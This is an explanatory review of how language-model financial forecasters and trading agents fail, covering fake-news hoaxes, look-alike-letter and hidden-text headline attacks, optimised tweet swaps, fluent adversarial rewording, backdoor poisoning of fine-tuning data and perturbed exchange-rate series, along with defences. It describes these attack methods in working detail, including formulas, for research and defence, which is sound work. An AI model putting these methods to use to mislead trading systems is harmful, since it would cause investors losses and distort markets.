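# How reliable are financial forecasts made by language models? Manipulated inputs, wrong predictions and the tests for both

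## How language models forecast markets and where their data come from

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. News wire reports, company filings, analysts' notes and social media posts arrive faster than any trading desk can read them, and some move prices. Researchers have therefore built systems that use language models to turn this text into a forecast, for instance that a share will fall tomorrow, and in some cases into an order to buy or sell.

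These forecasts can fail because someone may have altered or invented the text or prices that went into them, or because the system may never have had the skill that its published results suggested. Telling these two problems apart takes some knowledge of how the systems work, because "a language model that forecasts markets" can mean at least four designs that use different data.

### Four designs

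In the simplest design, a language model only labels the sentiment of each news item, as good or bad for a company, and a separate rule decides the trades. Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, scored 965,375 US news articles from 2010 to 2023 and ranked companies by score each day. Their rule bought the 20% of stocks with the highest scores and sold short the 20% with the lowest (a short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less). With OPT, an open model from Meta, they reported 74.4% accuracy in predicting the direction of returns and a gain of 355% between August 2021 and July 2023, after trading costs. *FinLlama* (2024) uses a similar method with a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 and reports a cumulative return of 308% from February 2015 to June 2021, against 83% for the S&P 500 index. Returns this large are a reason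 to suspect flaws in how the strategies were tested.

Language models continue sequences, and a price history is also a sequence. A developer can write out the last fifty closing prices as digits and have a general model continue the string, or can train a related network on prices alone. Neither method uses news. An older type of network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), can also forecast prices by processing the series one step at a time and updating a running summary. The LSTM in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) takes 50 days of prices and trading volumes and predicts the next day's price.

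A retrieval-based forecaster starts from a question, such as what a given share will return over the next five days. It searches a news archive or the web, gives the passages it finds to a language model, and returns the model's answer. In the simplest systems tested in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), the model gets five passages of about 220 words and makes one forecast. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt a much larger system, the AIA Forecaster, from its published description. In this system, ten copies of the model each run up to six searches and make a forecast, and a supervising model then compares the results. The supervisor can run further searches, but its own forecast replaces the average of the ten only when its confidence is high.

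A trading agent places orders based on its forecasts. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) describe it as a function that takes a snapshot of market data and text from news and social media. It returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, a price at which to take profits and a price at which to cut losses. Their agent is 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. This design doesn't require a person to review the forecast before the agent trades. Robinhood and some other retail brokers now let customers connect such agents to their accounts.

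### What fine-tuning changes

Most of the sentiment models in this literature started as general language models and then went through fine-tuning, that is, further training on a narrower set of data. FinBERT is a good example because the procedure is small enough to follow. (At least two models have that name. Kirtac and Germano, and also Rizvani and colleagues, used a later one by other researchers.)

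Araci (2019) built FinBERT from BERT, a Google model trained to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia. Araci first continued this training on 46,143 Reuters articles about finance, then used 4,845 sentences from financial news that 16 people with a background in finance and business had labelled positive, negative or neutral. For each training sentence, the model's label was compared with the human one, and the model's 110 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) were shifted slightly towards the right answer. The finished model matched the human label on 86% of all sentences, and on 97% of those where every annotator agreed. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 59%. Most of the improvement came from the labelled sentences, since leaving out the Reuters articles lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

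The annotators had to judge how the information in a sentence might affect the company's share price, not whether the sentence was true. A false profit warning that reads like a real one should therefore get the label "negative", and a model that gives it that label has classified it correctly.

FinGPT, a family of open financial models, uses share prices instead of human annotators to label news. *FinGPT* (Yang, Liu and Wang, 2023) labels each news item by the accompanying change in the share price. A follow-up, *Data-centric FinGPT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), labels an item positive if the price rises by more than 2%, negative if it falls by more than 2%, and neutral otherwise. This method is cheap and ties the label to what a trader cares about. However, a hoax that knocked 5% off a share price enters the training data as a correct example of negative news. The model then learns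 to react to such stories as the market did, even when the market was wrong.

Yang and colleagues also made fine-tuning affordable by using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of parameters, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation instead learns two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, with about 65,000 numbers in total, and adds their product to the frozen grid. Across FinGPT, this reduced the number of trainable parameters from 6.17 billion to 3.67 million. Yang and colleagues put the cost at under $300 per training run, compared with roughly $3 million for BloombergGPT, a financial model that Bloomberg trained from scratch.

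Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model forecast only modestly better than LLaMA, the general model they had started from. Overall accuracy rose from 45% to 48%. Among items that accompanied a move of more than 2%, the share labelled correctly rose from 6% to 19%. A simulated trading rule based on the fine-tuned model's labels returned 9.5%, while one based on LLaMA's labels lost 0.1%. Because the labels were so inaccurate, the higher return would need to be confirmed in a longer test before anyone relied on it.

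None of this lets a model check whether a new event happened. Suppose a model's training data end in March and a headline in June reports the arrest of a chief executive. The model's parameters contain no information about whether the arrest took place, and fine-tuning on sentences from earlier years does not add any. The model can at most evaluate whether the story is plausible and has the form of a news report, and a competent forger can write a false story that meets both conditions.

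Zhang and Stadie tested this directly. They first confirmed that their five models had no information about the period in question by asking each about 20 dated events of 2026; every answer was "unknown". They then showed four of the models single passages from a news archive and asked whether each was a fabrication. The models labeled 98% of the fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. More frequent training would narrow the gap between a model's data and the present, but Yang and colleagues call it impractical and prohibitively expensive, and the latest news would still be newer than the last training run. Searching for other reports of the same event is a better idea, although when an outlet breaks a true story, there are no other reports to find for a while.

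### One invented headline, from publication to order

Someone who made up a headline such as "Regulator opens accounting inquiry into Northfield Motors" (an invented company) could publish it on a social media account, a little-known news site or a press-release wire that distributes announcements for a fee. Zhang and Stadie point out that the commercial search services behind deployed forecasters index these paid wires together with the major publishers.

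Next, a collection program picks up the headline. The pipeline of Liu and colleagues draws on 34 sources, including 19 news services and eight social media sources. Its filters discard documents that are too short, too long, repetitive, full of odd characters or in the wrong language. A well-formed news report passes these filters whether or not it is true. Two cleaning steps also remove evidence that could help verify a report. One deletes web links, which may be the only pointer to an original document. The other keeps a single copy of near-identical items, so the text no longer shows how many outlets carried the story.

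From here the trading system of Rizvani and colleagues shows the rest of the route in detail. A language model assigns the headline to a company in the portfolio. FinBERT then gives it a score between −1 and 1. The system averages all of a company's scores for the day and takes the mean of the last seven daily averages, to smooth out noise. Separately, the LSTM forecasts tomorrow's price from past prices and volumes, and the system converts this to an expected percentage change. A weighted sum joins the two:

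combined score = w × expected price change + (1 − w) × seven-day sentiment

The system buys at the next morning's opening if the combined score exceeds a threshold, sells short if the score falls below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

Rizvani and colleagues tune the weight and the threshold on past data. As an illustration, suppose the weight is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05. Northfield's sentiment has been 0.2 every day for a week, and the LSTM predicts a rise of 0.5%. The combined score is 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.10, which is above the threshold, so the system buys. Now suppose the invented headline is the only item that day and scores −0.9. The seven-day average sentiment falls to (6 × 0.2 − 0.9) / 7, or about 0.04. This lowers the combined score to about 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the system does not buy.

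If five genuine headlines, each with a score of 0.2, had appeared on the same day, the combined score would have stayed near 0.09 and the system would still have bought. So a company with little news coverage is easier to target. Because of the smoothing, the false item's −0.9 also stays in the average for seven days unless someone removes it, even if Northfield denies the story within the hour.

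There are points along this route where an attacker could change something, and points where an operator could look.

| Stage | How someone could alter it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Invent a story, or take over a trusted account | Provenance: who published the item, where and when |
| Collection | Intercept the feed, or hide extra words in the page's code | A comparison with the text a human reader sees |
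| Matching to a company | Swap letters for look-alikes from another alphabet | Conversion of all letters to one standard form |
| Sentiment score | Word a report so that it scores far worse than the facts warrant | A second report from an independent outlet |
| Price forecast | Insert false values into the price history | Prices from a second supplier |
| Order | Tamper with the threshold or the account records | Limits on order size, or approval by a person |

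Most of these checks are ordinary and inexpensive. Yet Wang and Saxena report that none of the 15 academic trading schemes in their earlier survey both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' coverage. Operators do have a reason to keep using news. In a 14-month simulation on ten large US stocks, Rizvani and colleagues' system returned 7.9% on price forecasts alone and 19.2% with headlines added.

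### False text moved markets before language models

On 23 April 2013 a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted: "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The companies in the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in market value within three minutes, according to the estimate that Wang and Saxena cite.

Two later hoaxes used more formal channels. In May 2015 a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon appeared in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public filing system, and Avon's shares jumped. In September 2021 a press-release wire carried a false announcement that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency litecoin. Litecoin's price rose sharply and then fell back.

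Checking only the source would not have caught either case, because the tweet came from the Associated Press's real account and the Avon document was in the regulator's own system. Searching for a second report would have worked better, but only if the program waited for the result, and fast traders try to avoid waiting.

Slower deceptions also work. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* summarises research by the accounting scholars Austin Moss and Betty Liu on 125,475 articles from sites where members of the public write about stocks. In one of their examples, a false report in 2018 claimed that the real estate company Farmland Partners had fabricated earnings, and its shares fell by more than 40% in a day. People behind the report had already sold the shares short. Moss and Liu found that false articles cluster in the days before quarterly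 earnings announcements, when attention and uncertainty are high, and that their writers prefer companies with complicated accounts. Moss attributes part of the damage to investors who skip verification in order to act before anyone else, a weakness that automated traders built for speed share by design.

### False inputs, honest errors and flattering tests

A forecast can be wrong even when the input is true and nobody has altered it. Araci gives an example in which a company reported a pre-tax loss of 0.3 million euros, compared with 2.2 million a year earlier. The loss had shrunk, and the annotators labelled the sentence positive. FinBERT labelled it negative because it failed to work out which loss was larger. Errors also occur when the model interprets the text correctly, since a share can fall on good news.

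A separate problem is that a flawed test can overstate a model's skill. Kirtac and Germano labelled each article by whether the company's shares beat the market over the three days starting on the day of publication. They drew the test articles at random from the same years as the training articles. Two differently worded articles about one company on one day have the same label, and a random draw can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model may then score well by recognising the company and the week. The 74.4% figure therefore does not show how well the model would have done on news from a period it had never seen, though neither the figure nor the general idea of sentiment trading is necessarily wrong. A related fault, look-ahead bias, arises when the model's original training data already contain the outcome.

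Manipulated inputs and wrong predictions need largely different remedies, because checking sources does not correct a model that misreads a reported loss, and testing the model better does not stop hoaxes.

### Four measures and ten forecasts

Studies of manipulation use different percentages to report their results, and the same result can look mild or alarming depending on the percentage used. Suppose a system forecasts ten shares, A to J. An attacker then publishes a false report of bad news about each company, and the system forecasts again.

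| Shares | Clean forecast | Forecast with the false report | What the price did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | rise | fall | rose |
| C, D | rise | fall | fell |
| E, F | rise | rise | rose |
| G, H | fall | fall | fell |
| I, J | fall | fall | rose |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the manipulated input changes the output. Four of ten forecasts changed, which gives 40%. The reversal rate excludes forecasts G to J, which already matched the false reports. Four of the other six switched, which gives 67%. Counting every forecast that ended on the attacker's side, including G to J, would give 80%.

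Studies sometimes use the same name for measures they define differently. Wang and Saxena run each attack ten times and count a success whenever the agent's action or the number of shares differs, in either direction, from the decision it makes without the attack. By that standard, a system that still bought E and F but halved the orders would add two successes, raising the rate to 60%. Zhang and Stadie use the reversal rate as their main measure.

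Direction accuracy is the share of forecasts that correctly say whether the price will rise or fall. In the example, it is 60% both before the attack (A, B, E, F, G and H) and after it (C to H). The attacker changed four forecasts, which happened to make two right ones wrong (A and B) and two wrong ones right (C and D). An operator who tracked only accuracy would therefore not have noticed the attack.

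Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a second run on identical inputs can give a different answer. When Zhang and Stadie repeated runs on stock questions without any false article, 17% of the forecasts that had opposed the attacker's chosen direction changed sides. In that setting, a 20% reversal rate after adding a false article would mean the article had almost no effect.

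A detector's false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags as fake. If a detector screens the ten false reports together with twenty genuine articles, and flags nine of the false reports and six of the genuine articles, it has caught 90% of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 30%. At that rate, it still discards three in every ten genuine articles on a day when nobody attacks.

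## Small changes to tweets and headlines

An attacker can change a forecast without inventing an event, by replacing one word or even one character in a tweet or headline. A sentiment model converts text into numbers before labeling it, and the replacement can shift those numbers enough to turn a positive label into a negative one. The new word may mean nearly the same as the old one, so a person comparing the two versions would see no reason for a different forecast.

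### One extra tweet

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran what they believed to be the first such attack on models that process financial text. They attacked three neural networks built by academics: Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM. Each uses recent tweets about a company and its recent share prices to predict whether the share will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks in 2014 and 2015 and contained 10,824 instances, including 1,408 in the test set. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the experiment matters mainly for its method and the questions it left open.

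Twitter users could not edit other people's posts, but anyone could quote one. The attack therefore copies a genuine tweet about the company, swaps one word for a near-synonym, and posts the copy as a quote tweet. The model then receives the copy alongside the genuine tweets. The altered tweets, c′, come from this formula:

c′ = (1 − m·z)·c + m·z·u·S(c)

Here c is the day's tweets. The entries of m are 1 for each tweet to copy and 0 for the rest, and z uses 1s and 0s to mark the words to change. S(c) contains synonyms for every word, and u selects one of them. The selected synonym replaces the original word only where m·z is 1. The attack limits the number of 1s, and the main test allows one tweet and one word. The attack then searches for the m, z and u that push the model's output furthest from the correct answer.

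Trying every combination would take too long, so Xie and colleagues temporarily allow each entry to be a fraction between 0 and 1. This lets them calculate how a slight increase in each entry would change the model's output. They use the results to adjust the entries over a few steps, then round each one to 0 or 1.

The published method needs the model's own parameters to calculate the slopes, although IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* quotes one of the researchers as saying that an attacker doesn't need access to an investor's model. An outsider could prepare the tweet on a public model and hope that it also fools the investor's private model, but Xie and colleagues did not test that.

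The optimised tweets overturned between 11.8% and 19.7% of predictions, depending on the model and the search method. Randomly chosen word swaps overturned 4.5% on Stocknet, 5.1% on FinGRU and 11.9% on FinLSTM. Much of the apparent success on FinLSTM therefore came from adding an altered tweet, almost regardless of how it was altered. Deleting a word worked less well than replacing one, and on FinLSTM optimised deletions did no better than random ones. Allowing more changes helped only slightly.

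These percentages cover only predictions that were correct before the attack. A model that is right 60% of the time, which Xie and colleagues give as roughly the best anyone achieves on next-day moves, makes 60 correct forecasts out of 100. An attack with a 16.8% success rate, the higher of the two results on Stocknet, would turn about 10 of those into wrong ones and leave 50, no better than a coin toss. Random swaps, with a success rate of 4.5%, would leave about 57.

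However, an attacker can't know in advance which forecasts will be right. Someone who attacked all 100 would also turn some of the 40 wrong forecasts into right ones. If wrong forecasts flipped at the same rate as right ones, the attack would make about 10 right forecasts wrong and correct about 7 wrong ones, so accuracy would fall only from 60% to 57%. This matters less to an attacker who wants to push one share's forecast in one direction, regardless of whether it is accurate.

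The results of the trading simulation also need careful interpretation. A portfolio that bought every share Stocknet expected to rise, and sold it a day later, ended at 43% of its starting value under attack and at 75% without one. Since the strategy lost a quarter of its value even without an attack, few investors would have kept using it for two years. The additional loss under attack built up over many altered tweets, not one.

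Readers would probably also notice some of the changes. Xie and colleagues chose synonyms with similar word vectors, which are lists of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near a given word. Words with similar vectors often share a topic without being interchangeable. In the paper's own example, the replacement verb makes the sentence ungrammatical.

### Headlines that look unchanged on screen

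Rizvani and colleagues tried two alterations that leave the visible headline unchanged and so avoid awkward synonyms. They tested both on the trading system described earlier, which adds a week's average news sentiment to an LSTM's price forecast.

One way to alter a headline is to replace a few letters in a company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet. The Latin A and the Cyrillic A, for example, look identical in most typefaces, but computers store them as different numbers. A reader sees the same name, while the language model that assigns headlines to companies may not recognise it, in which case the system ignores the headline.

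The other alteration hides words in the code of a web page. The code can keep a browser from displaying part of a headline, but a program that collects the code will still pick that part up. Rizvani and colleagues used this method to insert a short negative phrase that the sentiment model received but readers could not see.

Rizvani and colleagues consider an attacker outside the trading firm who knows one of the ten stocks it trades. On a single day, the attacker alters every headline about that company but can't change prices or models. The researchers reran the 14-month simulation for each stock and each day, about 8,000 runs in all, and compared the final returns with the 19.2% that the system earned without an attack.

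On 1 August 2024, for example, the system received nine headlines about the chip maker Nvidia. It normally matched eight of them to the company, but none when they contained look-alike letters. The hidden phrase turned seven of the nine from positive to negative and made the other two more negative.

Over the whole period, look-alike letters kept the system from matching 5,957 of 6,012 headlines (99.1%) to their company, and hidden text reversed the sentiment of 65.6%. On average, look-alike letters lowered the final return by 3.7 percentage points and hidden text lowered it by 3.2 points. The system's owner would find this hard to notice, because the system still made a profit and there was no unattacked copy to compare it with.

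The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a loss of up to 17.7 percentage points of annual return. That figure comes from the worst single run, an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, and is actually the drop in return over 14 months, from 19.2% to about 1.5%. Altering Nvidia's headlines one day later would have raised the return by 4.6 points. An attacker choosing a day in advance could not have known which of the two attacks would lower the return.

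Even the average loss is surprisingly large. Adding news to the price forecasts had raised the system's return by 11.3 points over ten stocks and 14 months. Removing one company's headlines for one day then supposedly lowered it by a third of that amount. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to the way one different trade changes the money available for every later trade. But if the system is that sensitive, a late headline or a slightly different order price could also move the final return by several points, and luck may account for much of the 19.2%. Scrambling the later trades of a lucky run would lower its return on average, even if the attacker had no skill. A comparison with random disturbances, like the random word swaps in the tweet study, would show how much of the loss comes from the attack itself.

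Such changes would also be difficult to make in practice, because the nine Nvidia headlines would not normally all come from one editor. To change every headline about a large company on a given day, an attacker would need to control the news feed or its connection to the trading firm. A dishonest editor could alter only their own outlet's headlines, which would matter mainly for companies with little news coverage.

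### Fine-tuned models against general ones

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing FinBERT with two other fine-tuned financial models and seven general ones, mostly in their mid-2025 versions. The last column of the table doesn't distinguish between rises and falls in the return.

| Model | Return with no attack | Headlines matched to the right company, before and after look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Average change in return, look-alikes / hidden text (points) |
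|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLlama (fine-tuned) | 19.5% | 91% → 11% | 85% | 3.9 / 4.0 |
| FinBERT (fine-tuned) | 19.2% | 90% → 1% | 66% | 4.5 / 3.2 |
| FinGPT (fine-tuned) | 17.0% | 93% → 13% | 84% | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| o3 | 16.8% | 97% → 88% | 40% | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95% → 46% | 86% | 2.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 95% → 36% | 45% | 2.6 / 2.7 |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 94% → 36% | 81% | 2.6 / 2.8 |
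| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 89% → 14% | 46% | 3.5 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 95% → 50% | 43% | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 91% → 12% | 86% | 3.8 / 3.9 |

The fine-tuned models did badly on both attacks. The best result came from o3, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to o3 recognising and correcting the Cyrillic letters. Not all general models did well, though. Gemini Pro 1.5 was about as vulnerable as FinGPT, and o3 Pro, a version of o3 that spends more computation on each answer, matched barely half as many altered headlines as o3.

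The experiment can't show whether the weakness comes from fine-tuning or from size. The three fine-tuned financial models are also small, with at most about seven billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't include the general models they were made from.

Rizvani and colleagues see a trade-off, because the models with the highest normal returns lost the most under attack. By a rough calculation from their figures, choosing o3 over FinBERT costs 2.4 points of return if nobody attacks, and saves about 3.2 points on average if there is one day of look-alike letters. For an operator who cared only about returns, o3 would be the better choice only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months was above about 75%.

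That calculation relies on no-attack returns that are themselves unreliable. The best and worst models differ by 4.3 points, while altering one company's headlines on one day moved the return under FinBERT by 4.5 points on average. With differences this small, the models could easily rank differently over another 14 months.

The trading results for the other nine models are doubtful for a separate reason. For each model, the reported share of days on which look-alike letters affected trading equals the drop in matching accuracy to one decimal place (8.3 for o3, 44.5 for GPT-5, 80.4 for FinGPT). These figures should differ, because one is measured across headlines and the other across days, and the system's seven-day averaging should widen the gap. The match suggests that the trading figures were scaled from the headline figures and not simulated independently, so I trust the table's two middle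 columns more than its last one.

### Whether an altered headline would reach the model

In the simulation, Rizvani and colleagues altered the headlines just before the language model received them. Software between the publisher and the model might remove such changes, so the researchers also tested four free tools that programmers use to collect text from web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept all the hidden text, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None of the four converted look-alike letters to ordinary ones, and neither did the default settings of QuantConnect, OpenBB and Backtrader, which people use to build and test trading strategies. The tests used mid-2025 versions, and the researchers notified the platforms in September 2025.

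Many firms, however, get their news from data providers. Rizvani and colleagues also surveyed people who work in financial technology and received 27 answers to 83 invitations, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. Sixteen respondents said that providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for trading models. Rizvani and colleagues say they don't know whether those providers clean their headlines, which is the most important open question about this threat.

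About 70% of the respondents said using AI for news-driven trading was at least somewhat common. Twenty-four of the 27 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead a model into a wrong trade. That question covered every kind of malicious news, including completely made-up stories, and did not ask about invisible edits, so the answers support the experiment less than they seem to.

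### Character normalisation and displayed text

The standard remedy for look-alike letters is character normalisation, which converts characters that look the same to a single form before the model receives them. The routine built into most programming languages merges different encodings of one letter, such as an "é" stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. It does not merge Latin letters with Cyrillic ones, so a developer has to add a table of look-alikes.

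Rizvani and colleagues built such a filter. It undid their attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But a perfect score was guaranteed, because the filter applies the attack's own table of letter pairs in reverse. The test does not show how well the filter would handle substitutions missing from the table. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, also lists zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen but can split a word in the model's input.

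A longer table of lookalike characters catches more attacks but also damages more genuine text. A vertical bar can stand in for a lowercase L, but Rizvani and colleagues found a genuine headline in Refinitiv's data that used the bar to separate a bank's name from the title of a programme. Converting every bar would corrupt that headline. A less damaging rule flags any word that mixes two alphabets. It would leave an ordinary Russian headline alone and catch many altered company names, because letters such as N, V and D have no Cyrillic lookalike and would stay Latin. It would miss a name whose letters had all been replaced with Cyrillic lookalikes.

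To check for hidden words, an operator can compare the text in the page's code with the text a reader would see, then drop any words that appear only in the code or send them to a person for review. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store both versions, along with the source and retrieval time of each headline, so that an investigator can trace an alteration later.

It is hard to determine which text on a page a reader would see. Simple tools remove words that the page marks as hidden, but they may keep words that are too small or too pale to read. Running text recognition on a picture of the page comes closer to what a person sees, though Rizvani and colleagues cite research that found this unreliable too. Genuine pages also contain hidden text, such as labels for screen readers, so hidden text alone doesn't prove an attack. The filter's published test gives no false-positive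 rate, which an operator would need before letting the filter discard news automatically.

### Rewording in plain sight

Neither check helps against an attack that uses only ordinary characters and visible words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed one in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*. It adds text to a financial sentence in two stages. First, a search using the same temporary fractions as the tweet attack finds a string of word fragments that makes the model give a wrong label. The string is usually gibberish, so a second language model then rewrites it as fluent text.

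On FinBERT, the attack succeeded in 91.3% to 93.4% of cases, depending on the dataset and the original label. An older method that swaps words for synonyms succeeded in 6% to 9%. The abstract reports the best result, 93.4%, which was for positive tweets about financial news.

The experiment also tested BERT, the general model from which Araci built FinBERT. The new attack succeeded against BERT in 88% to 91% of cases, slightly less often than against FinBERT, while synonym swaps succeeded more often against BERT. These results suggest that financial fine-tuning makes little difference to how vulnerable a model is to such attacks.

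Liu, Li and colleagues then attacked three published designs for financial agents, each running on three general models. One agent, FinRobot, fell from 89.4% accuracy to 36.2% when running on Qwen3-8B. They call this a 53.2% attack success rate, which is the difference between the two accuracies. As a share of the originally correct answers, the loss is about 60%. The test data were sentences labelled for sentiment, and the accuracy near 90% before the attack shows that the task was much easier than forecasting next-day prices. The study did not measure trading returns.

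The study's main weakness is its claim that the attack preserves meaning. Liu, Li and colleagues measured this with a program that converts sentences into vectors and scores their similarity, and the altered sentences averaged 0.85 out of 1. Such scores depend heavily on topic, so "profits rose sharply" and "profits fell sharply" can score as similar although an investor would treat them as opposites. If the added text contains bad news, a model that switches from positive to negative has not made a mistake. A language model also produced the naturalness scores, so the study doesn't establish that people would find the text innocent.

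Other studies of rewording also rely on a model to judge meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper that targets FinBERT, uses the distance between sentences in a second model to limit how much the meaning can change. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to reword financial sentences and found both FinBERT and FinGPT vulnerable.

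*How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a newsletter piece by tommijohnsen, gives figures for what appears to be a version of the same method, with GPT-4o also checking that the sentiment stayed the same. FinBERT's label changed on 30% of the attacked sentences from Financial PhraseBank, which Araci used to train it, and on 50% and 54% in two other collections. FinGPT's label changed on 22% of the PhraseBank sentences and on a little over 40% in the others. Testing a model on familiar sentences may therefore make it look more robust than it is on new ones. The newsletter's attack needs no access to the model's internals, while the one in Leippold and Turetken's abstract does, which matters because a trading firm can keep its model private.

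Liu, Li and colleagues' attack does require that access, which is realistic for FinBERT, a public model, but not for a firm's private one. They also tried three defences, starting from a success rate of 92.5% on FinBERT:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds improbable | 88% |
| Adversarial detector | Uses a separate model trained to recognise attacks | 85% |
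| Adversarial training | Adds attacked examples to the training data | 75% |

The filter flagged only 11% of the fluent attack texts, compared with 34% of the texts from an older attack that produces gibberish. This is expected, since fluent text is by definition not improbable. None of these results includes a false-positive rate, so it is unknown how much genuine news would be wrongly flagged to get even the modest protection shown in the table.

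### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker could also alter the data a firm uses to fine-tune its model, which is called data poisoning. Attackers often do this to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes how an attacker inserts the trigger into a very small fraction of the training examples for one label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. It may then label a good report as negative whenever the trigger appears, while still doing well on ordinary test sentences.

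*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) considers an attacker outside the firm who supplies a small part of the fine-tuning data and has no control over the training or over what users later type. A firm that buys labelled news or pays crowd workers to label it is exposed to this kind of attack. FinGPT's method takes labels from price changes, so someone who briefly moved the price of a thinly traded share could change a training label without access to the dataset.

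No published experiment appears to have measured how poisoned fine-tuning data affects a financial language model's forecasts. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) names finance among the fields at risk, but its examples are misleading legal interpretations and incorrect medical guidelines. Zeng and colleagues' survey covers poisoned price forecasters and fraud detectors, neither of which is a language model. The closest measurement is in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which inserted backdoors into models that read sequences of financial transactions but don't forecast markets. One to three specific transactions were usually enough to trigger the backdoors, and the altered models could closely resemble the originals on clean data.

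The missing experiment would take little work. Araci's training collection has 4,845 sentences, so poisoning 1% of it means changing about 48. A researcher could make a company's name the trigger, fine-tune one model on the altered collection and another on the original, and compare how the two models label news about that company and other companies.

*A Study of Backdoors* proposes two defences that such an experiment could include. One counts words in the training data to find any that appear suspiciously often with one label. The other fine-tunes the model again on a small set of trusted examples. Word counts may work less well in finance because a company in real trouble will also appear mostly in negative sentences. A filter that removed its name would discard the news that a forecaster needs.

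## Altered price histories

Altered prices can mislead a forecaster that uses only past prices, though headlines can't. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how such forecasts change when every past value is moved slightly up or down. Their data included exchange rates, which makes this the closest published test of the problem for financial data.

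### How a language model continues a series of numbers

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. To give the model past exchange rates, a program might write 1.0842 as "1 0 8 4 2", followed by a comma and the next day's rate. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. The program repeats this until the text contains enough new values, then converts them back into numbers.

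LLMTime forecasts time series using a general language model without further training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral.

Time-LLM adapts a language model to a particular dataset. It adds a component that converts stretches of the series into a form close to the one the model uses for words, and it puts a text prompt in front. Training adjusts only the added parts, not the language model, so this is a lighter kind of fine-tuning than the one that produced FinBERT. The version in the experiment used GPT-2 and trained on 10% of each dataset.

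The company Nixtla trained its commercial model TimeGPT from the start on numerical time series rather than text. Liu, Jiang and colleagues still count it as a language model.

### An attack that needs only queries

The attacker in this experiment can't see the model's parameters or its training data, and doesn't know the true future values. They can only submit a series and look at the forecast that comes back. Each input has 96 past values and each forecast covers the next 48. The attacker looks for changes ρ that solve this problem:

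minimise L(f(X + ρ), T), with every entry of ρ between −ε and +ε

Here X is the list of past values, f is the model, and L measures how far the forecast is from a target T. The target is a series of random noise with the same average and spread as the input. An attacker would ideally maximise the forecast's distance from the true values, but those aren't known yet. The limit ε is 2% of the dataset's mean.

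The tweet attack described earlier used the model's parameters to calculate which changes would help. Without them, the attacker has to estimate. They add a tiny random pattern θ to the past values, ask for a new forecast, and calculate:

g = [L(with θ) − L(without θ)] / θ

The attack uses only the sign of each entry of g to decide whether that day's value goes up or down by the full 2%. The numerator in the formula for g is a single number shared by all 96 days, so the signs of g are either all the same as those of θ or all opposite. The formula therefore amounts to trying one random pattern of ups and downs, then applying either that pattern or its opposite at the full 2%. This takes two queries, and a more thorough search could probably do more damage.

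### Results on exchange rates

The exchange-rate dataset contains daily rates for eight countries' currencies from 1990 to 2016. The table shows the mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. For comparison, Liu, Jiang and colleagues also added random noise of the same intensity. They ran both tests on iTransformer and TimesNet as well, two forecasters that aren't language models. The percentages are calculated from their figures.

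| Model | Clean data | Random noise | Targeted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 0.038 | 0.042 (+11%) | 0.058 (+53%) |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.040 | 0.046 (+15%) | 0.068 (+70%) |
| LLMTime with Llama 2 | 0.043 | 0.050 (+16%) | 0.069 (+60%) |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 0.151 | 0.160 (+6%) | 0.219 (+45%) |
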